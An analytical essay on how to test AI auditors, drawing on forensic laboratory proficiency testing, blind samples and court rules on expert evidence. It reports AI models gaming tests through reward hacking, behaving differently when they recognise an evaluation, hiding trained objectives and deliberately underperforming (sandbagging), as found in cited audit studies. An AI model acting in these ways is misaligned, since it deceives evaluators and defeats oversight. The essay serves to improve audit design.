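A grader with a low error rate can still make a test for a rare ability misleading. Suppose a model completes 2% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the grader recognises every success but also passes 5% of the failures. The reported score will be 6.9%, and about seven in ten of the apparent successes will be marking errors. A grader that is too strict will make the score too low, and the auditor may miss the ability altogether.

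Some models also score points without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks their work. Evaluators call this "reward hacking". METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs. A hack that none of these methods catches counts as a success. To find out how often that happens, experts would need to mark a random sample of all the runs without seeing the original marks.

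Bean and colleagues did something like this in their own review. They used a language model to screen articles and compared its choices with human ones on a sample of 50. It scored 84% on a measure that penalises both articles it missed and articles it wrongly kept. Fifty is a small sample, but many evaluators publish less than that about their graders.

Automated marking works worst where the answer is a matter of judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote METR's November account of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than humans when METR had them score philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations,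 and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, although newer models had improved to "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, an evaluator who wants to test judgment probably needs human experts to do much of the marking, which makes the test slower and smaller.

### Models that recognise a test

The Houston firearms examiners may have answered differently when they realised that a case was a test. In an AI evaluation, the model being examined may also respond differently if it can recognise a test. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the auditor will overestimate how safe the model is in ordinary use.

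*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs inside six models that they can tell when they are being tested. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe at the best layer of every model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

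However, a probe can succeed simply because test prompts are often tidier than real ones, and a model may represent that difference without using it to decide how to behave. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers eight experiments on 37 open models and separates three questions: whether a model detects a test, whether it is only responding to the format, and whether its safety behaviour changes. The paper warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

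*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model had stated too often that it was being tested. This was equivalent to a firearms examiner's "inconclusive", and it seems to have been the right answer. But an auditor under Illinois law still has to deliver a report. The same paper notes that evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size.

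Evaluators can at least measure how easily frontier models distinguish a given evaluation from real use, using a tool released in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). An auditor could run it before relying on a test, and treat good behaviour on an easily recognised test as weak evidence. If a model failed to recognise the test, that would remove one reason to doubt the result, but it would not prove that the test measured the right thing.

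### The next version and the product around it

METR based its September judgment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot of the model. Developers often keep training a model after outsiders have tested it, and its successor may be far more capable. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, time horizons would grow eightfold between one annual Illinois audit and the next. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore applies only to one version on one date, and the auditor should state both.

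Even if the model stays the same, the developer can give it new tools or change the filters that screen its answers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed the literature on audits that look beyond the model to the data, software and people around it, and found only 58 relevant documents among 4,259. Some of these confused the model with the whole system. One was described as an audit of systems for detecting melanoma but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them.

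The review found no settled method for such an audit. The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 different qualities. About two-thirds proposed or described an audit method without applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than half did not specify an auditor's role. The researchers left out ISO's own standards and searched in late 2024, so they missed the credentials that have appeared since, but those would not provide a settled method.

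*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) likewise contrasts AI auditing with finance and healthcare, where auditors have standard tools and measures. A law can make the problem worse by defining the audit too narrowly. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

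### How often a flag would be right

Suppose evaluators solved all these problems well enough to measure an audit's accuracy, and found that it catches 90% of models with a certain flaw, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage work, and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If one model in 20 has the flaw, then 100 of every 2,000 models are flawed. The audit would flag 90 of those and 95 of the 1,900 sound models, so only 90 of its 185 flags, or about 49%, would be correct.

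The general formula is:

share of correct flags = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

In this formula, p is the share of models with the flaw (the base rate), s is the share of flawed models that the audit catches, and f is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. The same audit gives very different results when the base rate changes:

| Models with the flaw | Flags that are correct | Passed models that have the flaw |
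|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9.5% |

If one model in 20 has the flaw, a flag is a good reason to investigate further, but not enough to announce that a developer has built a dangerous model. A pass is more informative, since only about one in 180 models that pass has the flaw, though that may still be too many if the flaw could cause a catastrophe.

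To learn the two error rates, someone would have to run the audit on many models already known to be flawed or sound. If it caught 90 of 100 flawed models, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 82% to 95%. If it wrongly flagged 5 of 100 sound models, the interval for that rate would run from 1.6% to 11.3%. Because of that second range, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from about 30% to 74%, even if the catch rate and the proportion of flawed models were known exactly.

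These intervals also assume that the 100 models are independent. Researchers would probably make most of them by modifying a few existing models, and an audit that works on one variant may work on all the others from the same original. Researchers would also struggle to find models that are certainly sound, since nobody can prove that a large model has no hidden flaw. The base rate is even harder to establish, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. An auditor would have to estimate it using her own judgment, and she should state that judgment in her report.

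### An AI model compared with a blood sample

Toxicologists had some advantages that AI evaluators lack. A tissue sample does not react to being examined. Arsenic's chemistry has not changed since James Marsh published his test, so chemists could spend decades improving one method. An AI evaluator may have only a few months before the next model is released. Her test can also become less reliable once its questions are public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident.

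But in other ways an AI model is much easier to study than a body. The chemists in the Lafarge case used up most of the digestive tract before they could agree on what was in it. A developer can give two auditors exact copies of a model, and each auditor can run it thousands of times. If their results differ, the cause must be chance or how they tested it. An evaluator can also use copies to measure how a model reacts to being tested, by giving one copy a task in an obvious test and another copy the same task in what looks like ordinary work.

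Most usefully, researchers can train a copy of a model to have a known flaw. This "model organism" gives them ground truth, just as adding a measured amount of a drug to clean blood does for a toxicologist. AI researchers can plant the flaw in the same kind of model that auditors examine in practice, whereas researchers testing bite-mark analysis had to use slaughtered pigs in place of people.

These advantages depend on access, which developers control. An auditor who can use a model only through an API cannot keep a copy for someone else to check. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident in training, so an audit that catches 90% of planted flaws could catch a much smaller share of accidental ones.

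## Testing the examiners with samples whose answers are known

A laboratory can use a sound method and still report wrong results. The best way to find out how often this happens is to send it samples whose contents someone else knows. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) checked 13 drug-testing laboratories this way, and Hansen, Caudill and Boone published the results in 1985 as *Crisis in Drug Testing* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

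The laboratories tested urine for 262 methadone clinics, which treat people addicted to heroin and need to know whether they are still taking drugs. CDC staff prepared urine with and without measured amounts of each drug, and the clinics sent it in as if it came from patients. The error rates varied enormously between laboratories:

| Drug | Samples with the drug that laboratories missed | Samples without the drug that they reported as positive |
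|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

The share of cocaine samples that a laboratory missed ranged from 0% to 100%. False positives were mostly less common, but one laboratory reported methadone in two-thirds of the samples that contained none. Perhaps its staff expected to find methadone, because most real patients at these clinics were taking it.

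The laboratories did better on samples they knew were tests. Hansen and colleagues concluded that staff took more care with those than with routine work. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a CDC comparison in which most laboratories scored perfectly on declared tests but at least 27 percentage points lower on disguised ones. Some had given the declared samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory.

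### The federal drug-testing programme

These errors mattered to many more people after President Reagan ordered federal agencies in 1986 to test employees in sensitive jobs. A false positive could now end someone's career. Declared tests revealed few problems. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported 94.9% accuracy among the 465 laboratories in the College of American Pathologists' latest survey. However, only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled with either of the two main testing agencies.

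The government needed a way to decide which laboratories to trust. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, describe a pilot in which 50 commercial laboratories received both declared and blind samples, as part of the work on accreditation guidelines. The Department of Health and Human Services published its mandatory guidelines in April 1988 and set up the National Laboratory Certification Program to enforce them. (Despite its name, the programme accredits laboratories.)

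To be certified, a laboratory had to pass an inspection and three rounds of declared samples, which it knew were tests. It had to screen each specimen with one chemical method and confirm any positive with a second, more specific one, gas chromatography–mass spectrometry. It then faced regular declared tests and repeat inspections. The agencies whose staff it tested also had to send it blind samples, most containing no drug. In the first 90 days of a new testing programme, these had to equal at least half the specimens an agency submitted, up to 500. Later the minimum fell to 10%, and it is now 3%. The department could suspend a laboratory at once if its errors put employees at risk, or revoke its certification.

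The certified laboratories have since built a good record. In 2017 the Department of Transportation, whose rules cover lorry drivers, pilots and railway crews, stopped requiring employers to send blind samples, which had turned up very few errors. It is hard to know how much the blind samples contributed to the improvement, because the government introduced the second chemical test and the inspections at the same time. The laboratories also had the fairly narrow job of testing for a short list of drugs, each with a fixed concentration above which a result counted as positive. The armed forces have run blind checks on their own drug laboratories since the 1980s but have not published the data in scientific journals.

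### Why declared tests flatter

Most forensic laboratories still rely on declared tests, which accreditation requires. Even honest staff treat test samples differently from real ones. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, though they would analyse a real sample only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work to recalibrate their instruments before a test.

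The tests are often easy too, partly because the laboratories are the customers. Scurich and Albright report that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a large American supplier, has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. A laboratory that fails has to investigate and perhaps retrain people, so it has little reason to buy a harder test. Error rates on the company's firearms tests are usually 1% or less. Examiners cite their perfect scores in court, although the company states that its tests do not establish error rates for the field.

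The company's 2023 bullet test, which produced many false matches, was a rare exception. Even that test included one bullet from a completely different type of gun, which 98% of examiners correctly excluded. Such a question can identify examiners who lack basic competence, but it can't distinguish good examiners from average ones.

Examiners can also look worse than they are when they know they are being tested, if the knowledge makes them too cautious. According to Undark, a 2022 survey suggested that firearms examiners call about 20% of their ordinary cases inconclusive, but the rate has exceeded 50% in studies where they know they are being tested. Caution may not explain the whole gap, because the survey relied on examiners' own reports and the study samples may have been harder.

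### Houston's fake cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center began secretly adding fake cases to its own work in 2015, starting with toxicology. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center makes them. Staff in a separate quality division buy blood with a known amount of alcohol, put it in a standard police kit, and invent a driver with a name, a licence number and a plausible Houston address. The police let the division use real case numbers and real officers' names. The kit then goes through the police property room like any other evidence.

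Analysts know that any case might be fake, and they are good at spotting fakes. Some noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. A fingerprint analyst objected that nobody holds a crowbar the way the prints implied. Test bullets fired into a water tank looked too clean, so the firearms manager tried other targets, including a cow's liver. An analyst who correctly reports a fake wins a $10 coffee card from the laboratory's director, and one who reports a real case as fake owes him a dollar. The bet encourages analysts to explain how they recognized a fake.

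By the end of 2018 the laboratory had submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901 of them, and analysts had recognised 51. It judged every completed sample satisfactory. The last column below gives the highest error rate that remains plausible after a perfect score:

| Section | Samples completed | Recognised as tests | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
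| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 11.3% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 17.1% |

The toxicology result is impressive. The firearms result is compatible with an error rate of one in nine, and "satisfactory" is a lenient standard there because an inconclusive answer can pass. Neuman and colleagues found many such answers. The firearms section's managers also make its samples and decide whether its answers are acceptable, so this part of the programme is less independent than the rest.

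Supplies for the blind tests cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood. The declared tests the laboratory bought that year cost about $28,000. Salaries probably cost much more. Hundl and colleagues do not count them, but suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

Blind samples also test the refrigerators, the packaging and the paperwork. In 2016 a refrigerator failed while holding 529 toxicology samples, 16 of which were blind samples with known alcohol levels. Staff analysed those 16 and found that the levels had not changed, which was good evidence that the real samples were sound. On another occasion an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in a sample meant to be pure cocaine. The quality division had contaminated the sample during preparation.

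The programme continues on a smaller scale than the laboratory once planned. Its targets for 2018 added up to about 71 samples a month, but it submitted 350 in all of 2024, or about 29 a month, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). Staff from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation visited to learn about the programme after allegations of data manipulation. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Complaint 2127 Final Report* (2024) proposes showing courts how firearms examiners performed in tests with known answers, and presents Houston's blind results this way.

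### What the examiner already believes

Blind samples can show how often examiners make errors, but not why. One common cause is that examiners know details of a case that are irrelevant to the evidence they are examining.

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror, working with Charlton and Péron, tested whether context could change fingerprint examiners' conclusions. They chose five experienced examiners and found, for each, a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague then presented the pair as the prints that the FBI had wrongly matched in the notorious Mayfield case. Three examiners said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original answer.

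Five examiners is a tiny sample, and the Mayfield story was an unusually strong hint. In a second experiment, published the same year, Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each, all from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with a more ordinary hint, such as that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed 4 of 24 answers with a hint and 2 of 24 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two changes made without a hint are arguably just as worrying, because the examiners were judging the same pairs again with no added information.

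The argument became much angrier when Dror turned to forensic pathology. In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Pathology Decisions* (2021), he and six colleagues, some of them forensic pathologists, gave 133 pathologists the same medical findings about a young child who had died of a head injury. Some read that the child was Black and had been in the care of his mother's boyfriend, while others read that he was white and had been in the care of his grandmother. More than half of the pathologists answered "undetermined". Among the rest, most who read about the boyfriend chose homicide, and most who read about the grandmother chose accident. Dror's team also examined ten years of death certificates for young children in Nevada and found that homicide rulings were more common, relative to accident rulings, when the child was Black.

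The National Association of Medical Examiners objected strongly, and dozens of pathologists called for the journal to retract the paper, but it did not. Their best criticism was that the experiment changed both the child's race and the carer, so it cannot show which mattered. They also argued that a pathologist should consider the circumstances when ruling on the manner of death, and that an unrelated boyfriend is statistically more likely than a grandmother to kill a child. The Nevada figures have a similar weakness, because nobody knew how many of the deaths really were homicides.

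These objections are mostly sound, and the study does not prove that pathologists are racially biased. But if a pathologist's ruling depends partly on the caretaker being a boyfriend, the jury will count that fact twice, because it will hear who was looking after the child and also hear the ruling as if it were separate medical evidence.

Laboratories can withhold some of this information from analysts. Houston introduced case managers in 2015 to stand between the police and the analysts. Its toxicologists could previously read the whole police file, but now get a barcoded tube and the type of offence. The laboratory cannot withhold everything, because a DNA analyst may need the victim's account to know which part of a shirt to test, and the laboratory's software cannot hide every field.

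An AI auditor is exposed to the same kind of influence. She may read the developer's account of why its model is safe before she opens any test records, and a developer that pays for the audit probably wants her to. Her firm could have one person mark a sample of the raw records first, without knowing which model they came from or what the developer concluded.

### Searching for planted flaws

AI researchers have begun to test auditors on models with known flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a goal it would not admit to. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model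 on fake documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It began exploiting others as well, which suggested that it had learned to seek high scores in general, whatever the user wanted.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

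A single failure only weakly suggests that auditors need deep access. The training data was also unusually helpful, since it contained the documents that had taught the model about the errors. A flaw that arises by accident will not come with a written description. Every team also knew there was something to find, so the exercise could not show how often they would have reported a flaw in a sound model.

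Later work covers more flaws and uses AI agents to search for them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained the models not to confess when asked. They then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour. The best tools used other AI models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Tools for examining a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the investigator did best without them.

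The two exercises tested different things, which may help explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier one about access. Human teams with training data may get more from deep access than an agent that has not learned to use its tools well. Several tools found useful clues when the researchers tested them in isolation, but did not improve the agent's results. An audit firm could similarly buy good tools and wrongly assume that its staff can use them.

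All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so it measures misses much better than false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) included sound models. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which. A little extra training on the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, so a sudden jump in the score did not prove deception.

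### When government institutes test the same model

Laboratories can also check their work through interlaboratory comparisons, in which an organiser sends portions of one sample to many laboratories. If one laboratory's result is far from the others, something probably went wrong there.

The network of government AI institutes has run similar exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a second exercise, led by Singapore, the members gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and compared an AI grader's marks with human ones. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. The institutes found that small choices in how they set up a test could change the results, which matters when comparing scores from two auditors.

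These exercises were meant to improve methods, and no institute passed or failed. Nobody knew the right answers either. If ten institutes use the same flawed prompts, they may agree closely and all be wrong. The network could turn its next exercise into a proficiency test by including a model with a planted flaw without telling the participants.

### A proficiency test for AI auditors

Suppose a testing body prepared 20 models from several different originals, ten with planted flaws and ten without. The auditor would not know how many were flawed, and the number would change from one round to the next. The sound models would need about as much extra training as the flawed ones, on something harmless, so that she could not pick out the flawed models just by looking for signs of alteration. She would have the same access and time as in a real audit.

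The auditor would report a flaw, no flaw or "inconclusive" for each model, and describe any flaw she found. The testing body would count misses, false alarms and inconclusive answers separately, and would give no credit for flagging a model for the wrong reason. It would need an income that did not depend on keeping the auditors happy.

The pass mark might be at least nine of the ten flawed models and at least nine of the ten sound ones. If each answer is independent, the chance of passing depends on how often the auditor is right about any one model:

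| Right about each model | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.01% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 95% | 84% |

The test would stop people who guess, but one mediocre auditor in seven would pass and one good auditor in six would fail. Telling good auditors from mediocre ones would take several rounds, and preparing 20 convincing models is expensive. An auditor with a perfect score in one round could still have a false positive rate as high as 26%.

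A declared test would make AI auditors look better than they are, as it did with the drug laboratories, because a firm could assign its best people and have them work extra hours. Houston's solution is hard to copy in full, since a laboratory with thousands of cases a year can hide a few hundred fakes among them, but an audit firm may have only a handful of clients. The firm's quality staff could instead hide smaller things, such as a few altered transcripts among the thousands that an auditor has to mark, or a test record with the wrong model version. They would have to remove these before the firm reported, and the developer would have to agree to the testing, as Houston's police did.

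The main weakness of any such test is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, just as a test bullet may be cleaner than one from a crime scene. AuditBench found that the difficulty depended heavily on how a behaviour was planted. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples, and further training to resist questioning made the search harder still. Nobody knows where natural flaws fall on this scale.

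Developers could contribute unreleased versions of their own models in which they had found a real flaw. These would make more realistic tests, provided the details stayed secret. But the tests would cover only flaws that somebody had found, so an auditor who caught every one might still miss the kind that developers overlook.

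## How courts decide which experts may testify

A forensic examiner who has never taken a blind test can still give evidence if the judge allows it. The judge is deciding admissibility, which means whether the court will hear a piece of evidence or an expert's opinion. American judges use two main tests, and they admitted bite-mark and bullet-lead evidence under both. Under the older test, from 1923, the judge asks whether experts in the field accept the method. Under the newer one, from 1993, the judge has to examine the science and decide whether the method is reliable.

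### Frye's lie detector

James Frye confessed to a murder in Washington, D.C., then retracted the confession, saying he had expected a share of the reward for his own conviction. The psychologist William Marston gave him a lie-detector test in jail and concluded that he was innocent, according to the National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Marston measured systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat. He theorized that lying takes effort and telling the truth does not, so a liar's pressure climbs as the questions get closer to the lie, while an honest but nervous person's pressure starts high and gradually falls.

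The trial judge would not let Marston testify or run the test in front of the jury, which convicted Frye. The appeal court agreed with the judge. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Frye v. The United States*, wrote that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before an expert may rely on it. He thought physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted Marston's test. He did not explain how a judge should identify the right field, or how many of its members had to agree.

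The rule is attractive because a judge can apply it without understanding blood pressure, as long as she finds out what the people who understand it think. But the answer depends on whom she asks. A judge who asked only astrologers would find that astrology is generally accepted, and firearms examiners are nearly unanimous in accepting firearms comparison. The rule can also keep out a good new method until the rest of the field accepts it.

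The Illinois phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" raises the same problem for AI auditors, because many of the people whose acceptance would count are employed by AI developers or hope to sell audits to them.

Several large states still use a version of Frye, including California, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington. California applies it to new scientific techniques, and its judges must also check whether the material an expert relies on supports her opinion. Other states have switched to the newer test, including Florida in 2019 and Maryland in 2020.

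### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

The federal courts stopped using the Frye test because of a lawsuit over a morning-sickness drug. Two boys, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, had serious birth defects, which their families blamed on Bendectin, the drug their mothers had taken while pregnant. No published study of patients had linked the drug to birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemistry and their own unpublished reanalysis of earlier data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept this kind of evidence as proof.

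In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, had replaced the Frye test. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's method was reliable. Justice Harry Blackmun suggested five questions, which Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, restates in a murder case about bullets:

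- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Do experts generally accept it?

The Frye question is still one of the five questions courts consider, but no single answer decides whether an expert may testify. When the appeal court applied the new test, it excluded the families' experts again.

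The Supreme Court made two additions in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. Otherwise an expert could describe a respectable method, then announce a result that it did not support. The Court also told appeal judges to overturn rulings on expert testimony only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method, and an appeal court may uphold both.

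*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) was about a burst tyre on a minivan. The injured family's expert had examined the tyre by eye and by touch and blamed a defect. The Court held that judges must also check the reliability of technical and experience-based experts, although they can adapt the questions to the field. A forensic expert such as a firearms examiner could therefore no longer avoid the questions by arguing that his skill was a craft and not a science.

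### What the party offering the expert must show

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has included the Daubert requirements since 2000, but many judges applied them weakly. Shelton, the Michigan judge who called credentials "appealing shortcuts", writes in *New rules for better science in forensic science* that judges often refused to hold a hearing even when the defence asked for one. Some admitted a method because courts had always admitted it, and in effect required the defence to prove that it was unreliable. Shelton blames judges' unwillingness to apply the rule more than its wording.

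The version of the rule in force since 1 December 2023 puts the burden explicitly on the party that offers the expert. That party must show the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

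Lawyers can no longer answer a challenge to a doubtful method by saying that the jury can decide how much it is worth, because the judge has to be satisfied first. The last requirement is aimed at experts who claim too much. The committee that drafted the change called it "especially pertinent" to forensic evidence, according to *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023). For example, an examiner may have good grounds to say that two bullets carry similar marks, but not to rule out every other gun in the world.

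There is little good evidence yet on what the amendment has changed. In 2025 one federal appeal court ordered a new trial over a $20 million patent award against Google because the trial judge should have excluded an expert on damages. Another, in a case about the weedkiller Roundup, held that judges should not start from a presumption in favour of admitting experts. Both were civil cases, and each ruling favoured a large company. They don't show whether trial judges have become stricter overall or whether criminal defendants have benefited.

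### Can judges assess the science?

Blackmun was confident that judges could do this work. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who partly dissented in Daubert, was not. He wrote that he did not know what his colleagues meant by a theory's "falsifiability", and suspected that some other federal judges wouldn't either. (A theory is falsifiable if some possible result would prove it wrong.)

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) reports a survey of 400 state trial judges that seems to support Rehnquist's concern. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, but only about 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. They did far better on peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can check without examining any data. The survey is old, and judges interviewed by telephone may do worse than judges who have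 read the briefs and heard both sides' experts. Still, it suggests that judges who are supposed to apply Daubert may fall back on asking what the field thinks, as they would under Frye.

Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, looked for a practical difference between the two standards. A company sued for an injury in state court can often move the case to federal court, where Daubert applies. If companies expected Daubert to exclude more of their opponents' experts, they should have moved cases less often once the state adopted it too. Cheng and Yoon found no such effect. Their data reflect what defence lawyers expected, not what judges did, but with a lot of money at stake, those lawyers had good reason to notice a difference.

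Whether a case is civil or criminal seems to matter more than which test the court uses to admit experts. *Navigating Expert Reliability* (Risinger, 2000) reviewed federal rulings from the years after Daubert. Civil defendants who challenged a plaintiff's expert succeeded about two-thirds of the time, while criminal defendants who challenged a prosecution expert succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Groscup and colleagues (2002) examined nearly 700 appellate opinions in criminal cases and found that Daubert had not changed how often courts admitted experts.

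Courts have often examined experts more strictly when money was at stake than when someone could go to prison. Part of this gap may be justified. Much prosecution evidence is routine chemistry, such as identifying cocaine, whereas plaintiffs in injury cases often need an expert with a new theory of what made them ill. Published opinions are also a skewed sample of what happens in courtrooms. But money probably explains some of the gap, since a drug company can hire several scientists to challenge one expert, while a public defender may struggle to pay for any. Judges may also be reluctant to exclude evidence that could convict a murderer.

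### Shaken babies in New Jersey

Darryl Nieves's son, whom the court calls D.J., was born 15 weeks early. As an infant he had bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retinas and signs of brain dysfunction. Doctors have associated this "triad" with violent shaking since the 1970s. D.J. had no external sign of a blow and no identified neck injury. A paediatrician was prepared to tell the jury that shaking was the only explanation. She had reached the same diagnosis in the case of another father, Michael Cifelli.

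In November 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court excluded her testimony in both cases by six votes to one. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Bans ‘Shaken Baby Syndrome’ Evidence in Nationwide First* (2025) reported that no other state had blocked the theory in cases without other injuries.

*State v. Darryl Nieves* (Pierre-Louis, 2025) traces the diagnosis of shaken baby syndrome to a 1968 experiment in which the neurosurgeon Ayub Ommaya put monkeys through simulated rear-end car crashes at 30 miles per hour. He found that whiplash alone could injure the brain. In the early 1970s, two other doctors used his results to argue that shaking could do the same to a baby, though nobody had shown that a person can shake a baby that hard. Ann-Christine Duhaime tested the idea on infant models in 1987 and concluded that shaking without an impact did not produce the syndrome. In 2002, Ommaya criticised how others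 had used his study.

New Jersey had by then adopted a test like Daubert for criminal cases, but these two cases had started earlier, so the court applied Frye and had to choose the field whose acceptance counted. The majority chose two, medicine and biomechanics (the study of forces on the body), and required prosecutors to show general acceptance in both. Many doctors accepted the diagnosis, but the prosecutors lost because they had called no biomechanics expert and conceded that engineers disagreed about the effects of shaking alone.

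Prosecutors also relied on studies of carers who had confessed to shaking a child. The court's majority answered that some confessions are false and others are incomplete. For example, someone who shook a baby and then struck its head might admit only to the shaking.

Justice Rachel Wainer Apter's dissent makes a strong case for deferring to scientists. More than a dozen medical societies had endorsed a 2018 statement supporting the diagnosis, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 67,000 members. Doctors had spent more than two months looking for other causes of D.J.'s symptoms. A baby thrown onto a mattress may have no bruises, so a lack of marks does not rule out an impact. Every other state admitted the diagnosis. In her view, the majority had let a few engineers veto the consensus of the doctors who treat these children.

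She is right that the choice of field decided the case. If doctors alone had counted, the prosecutors would probably have won. But the number of doctors who accept a diagnosis is poor evidence of how often it is correct, because doctors rarely learn whether they were right. Researchers cannot shake babies in an experiment, and confessions are unreliable evidence of what happened. The engineers have a similar problem, since they test models rather than real infants. Because the science was so uncertain, the outcome depended heavily on the burden of proof, which Frye placed on the prosecutors.

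The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The defence experts agreed that shaking a baby is dangerous. Prosecutors can still present evidence of an impact or other abuse, and can offer the shaking theory again under the newer test if better research appears.

### Firearms comparison in Maryland and elsewhere

In 1923, the year Frye was decided, the Illinois Supreme Court called it "preposterous" for a police officer to claim that a bullet came from one particular Colt pistol. Other courts were soon more willing to accept such testimony. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* describes how Major Calvin Goddard, who founded a private crime laboratory, impressed judges in the late 1920s, and how later judges cited the earlier rulings without examining the method again.

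Daubert did not change this at first. It gave judges the power to ask about error rates in 1993, but most did not use it on firearms examiners until prominent scientists had raised the question. In 2005 the federal judge Nancy Gertner found that a firearms examiner had relied mainly on his own subjective judgment. She admitted his evidence anyway, noting that every court since Daubert had done so, but barred him from saying that he had excluded every other gun. More than half of the rulings that discuss firearms examiners' evidence date from after 2010, following the National Research Council's critical report of 2009. Challenges surged again after PCAST's report in 2016.

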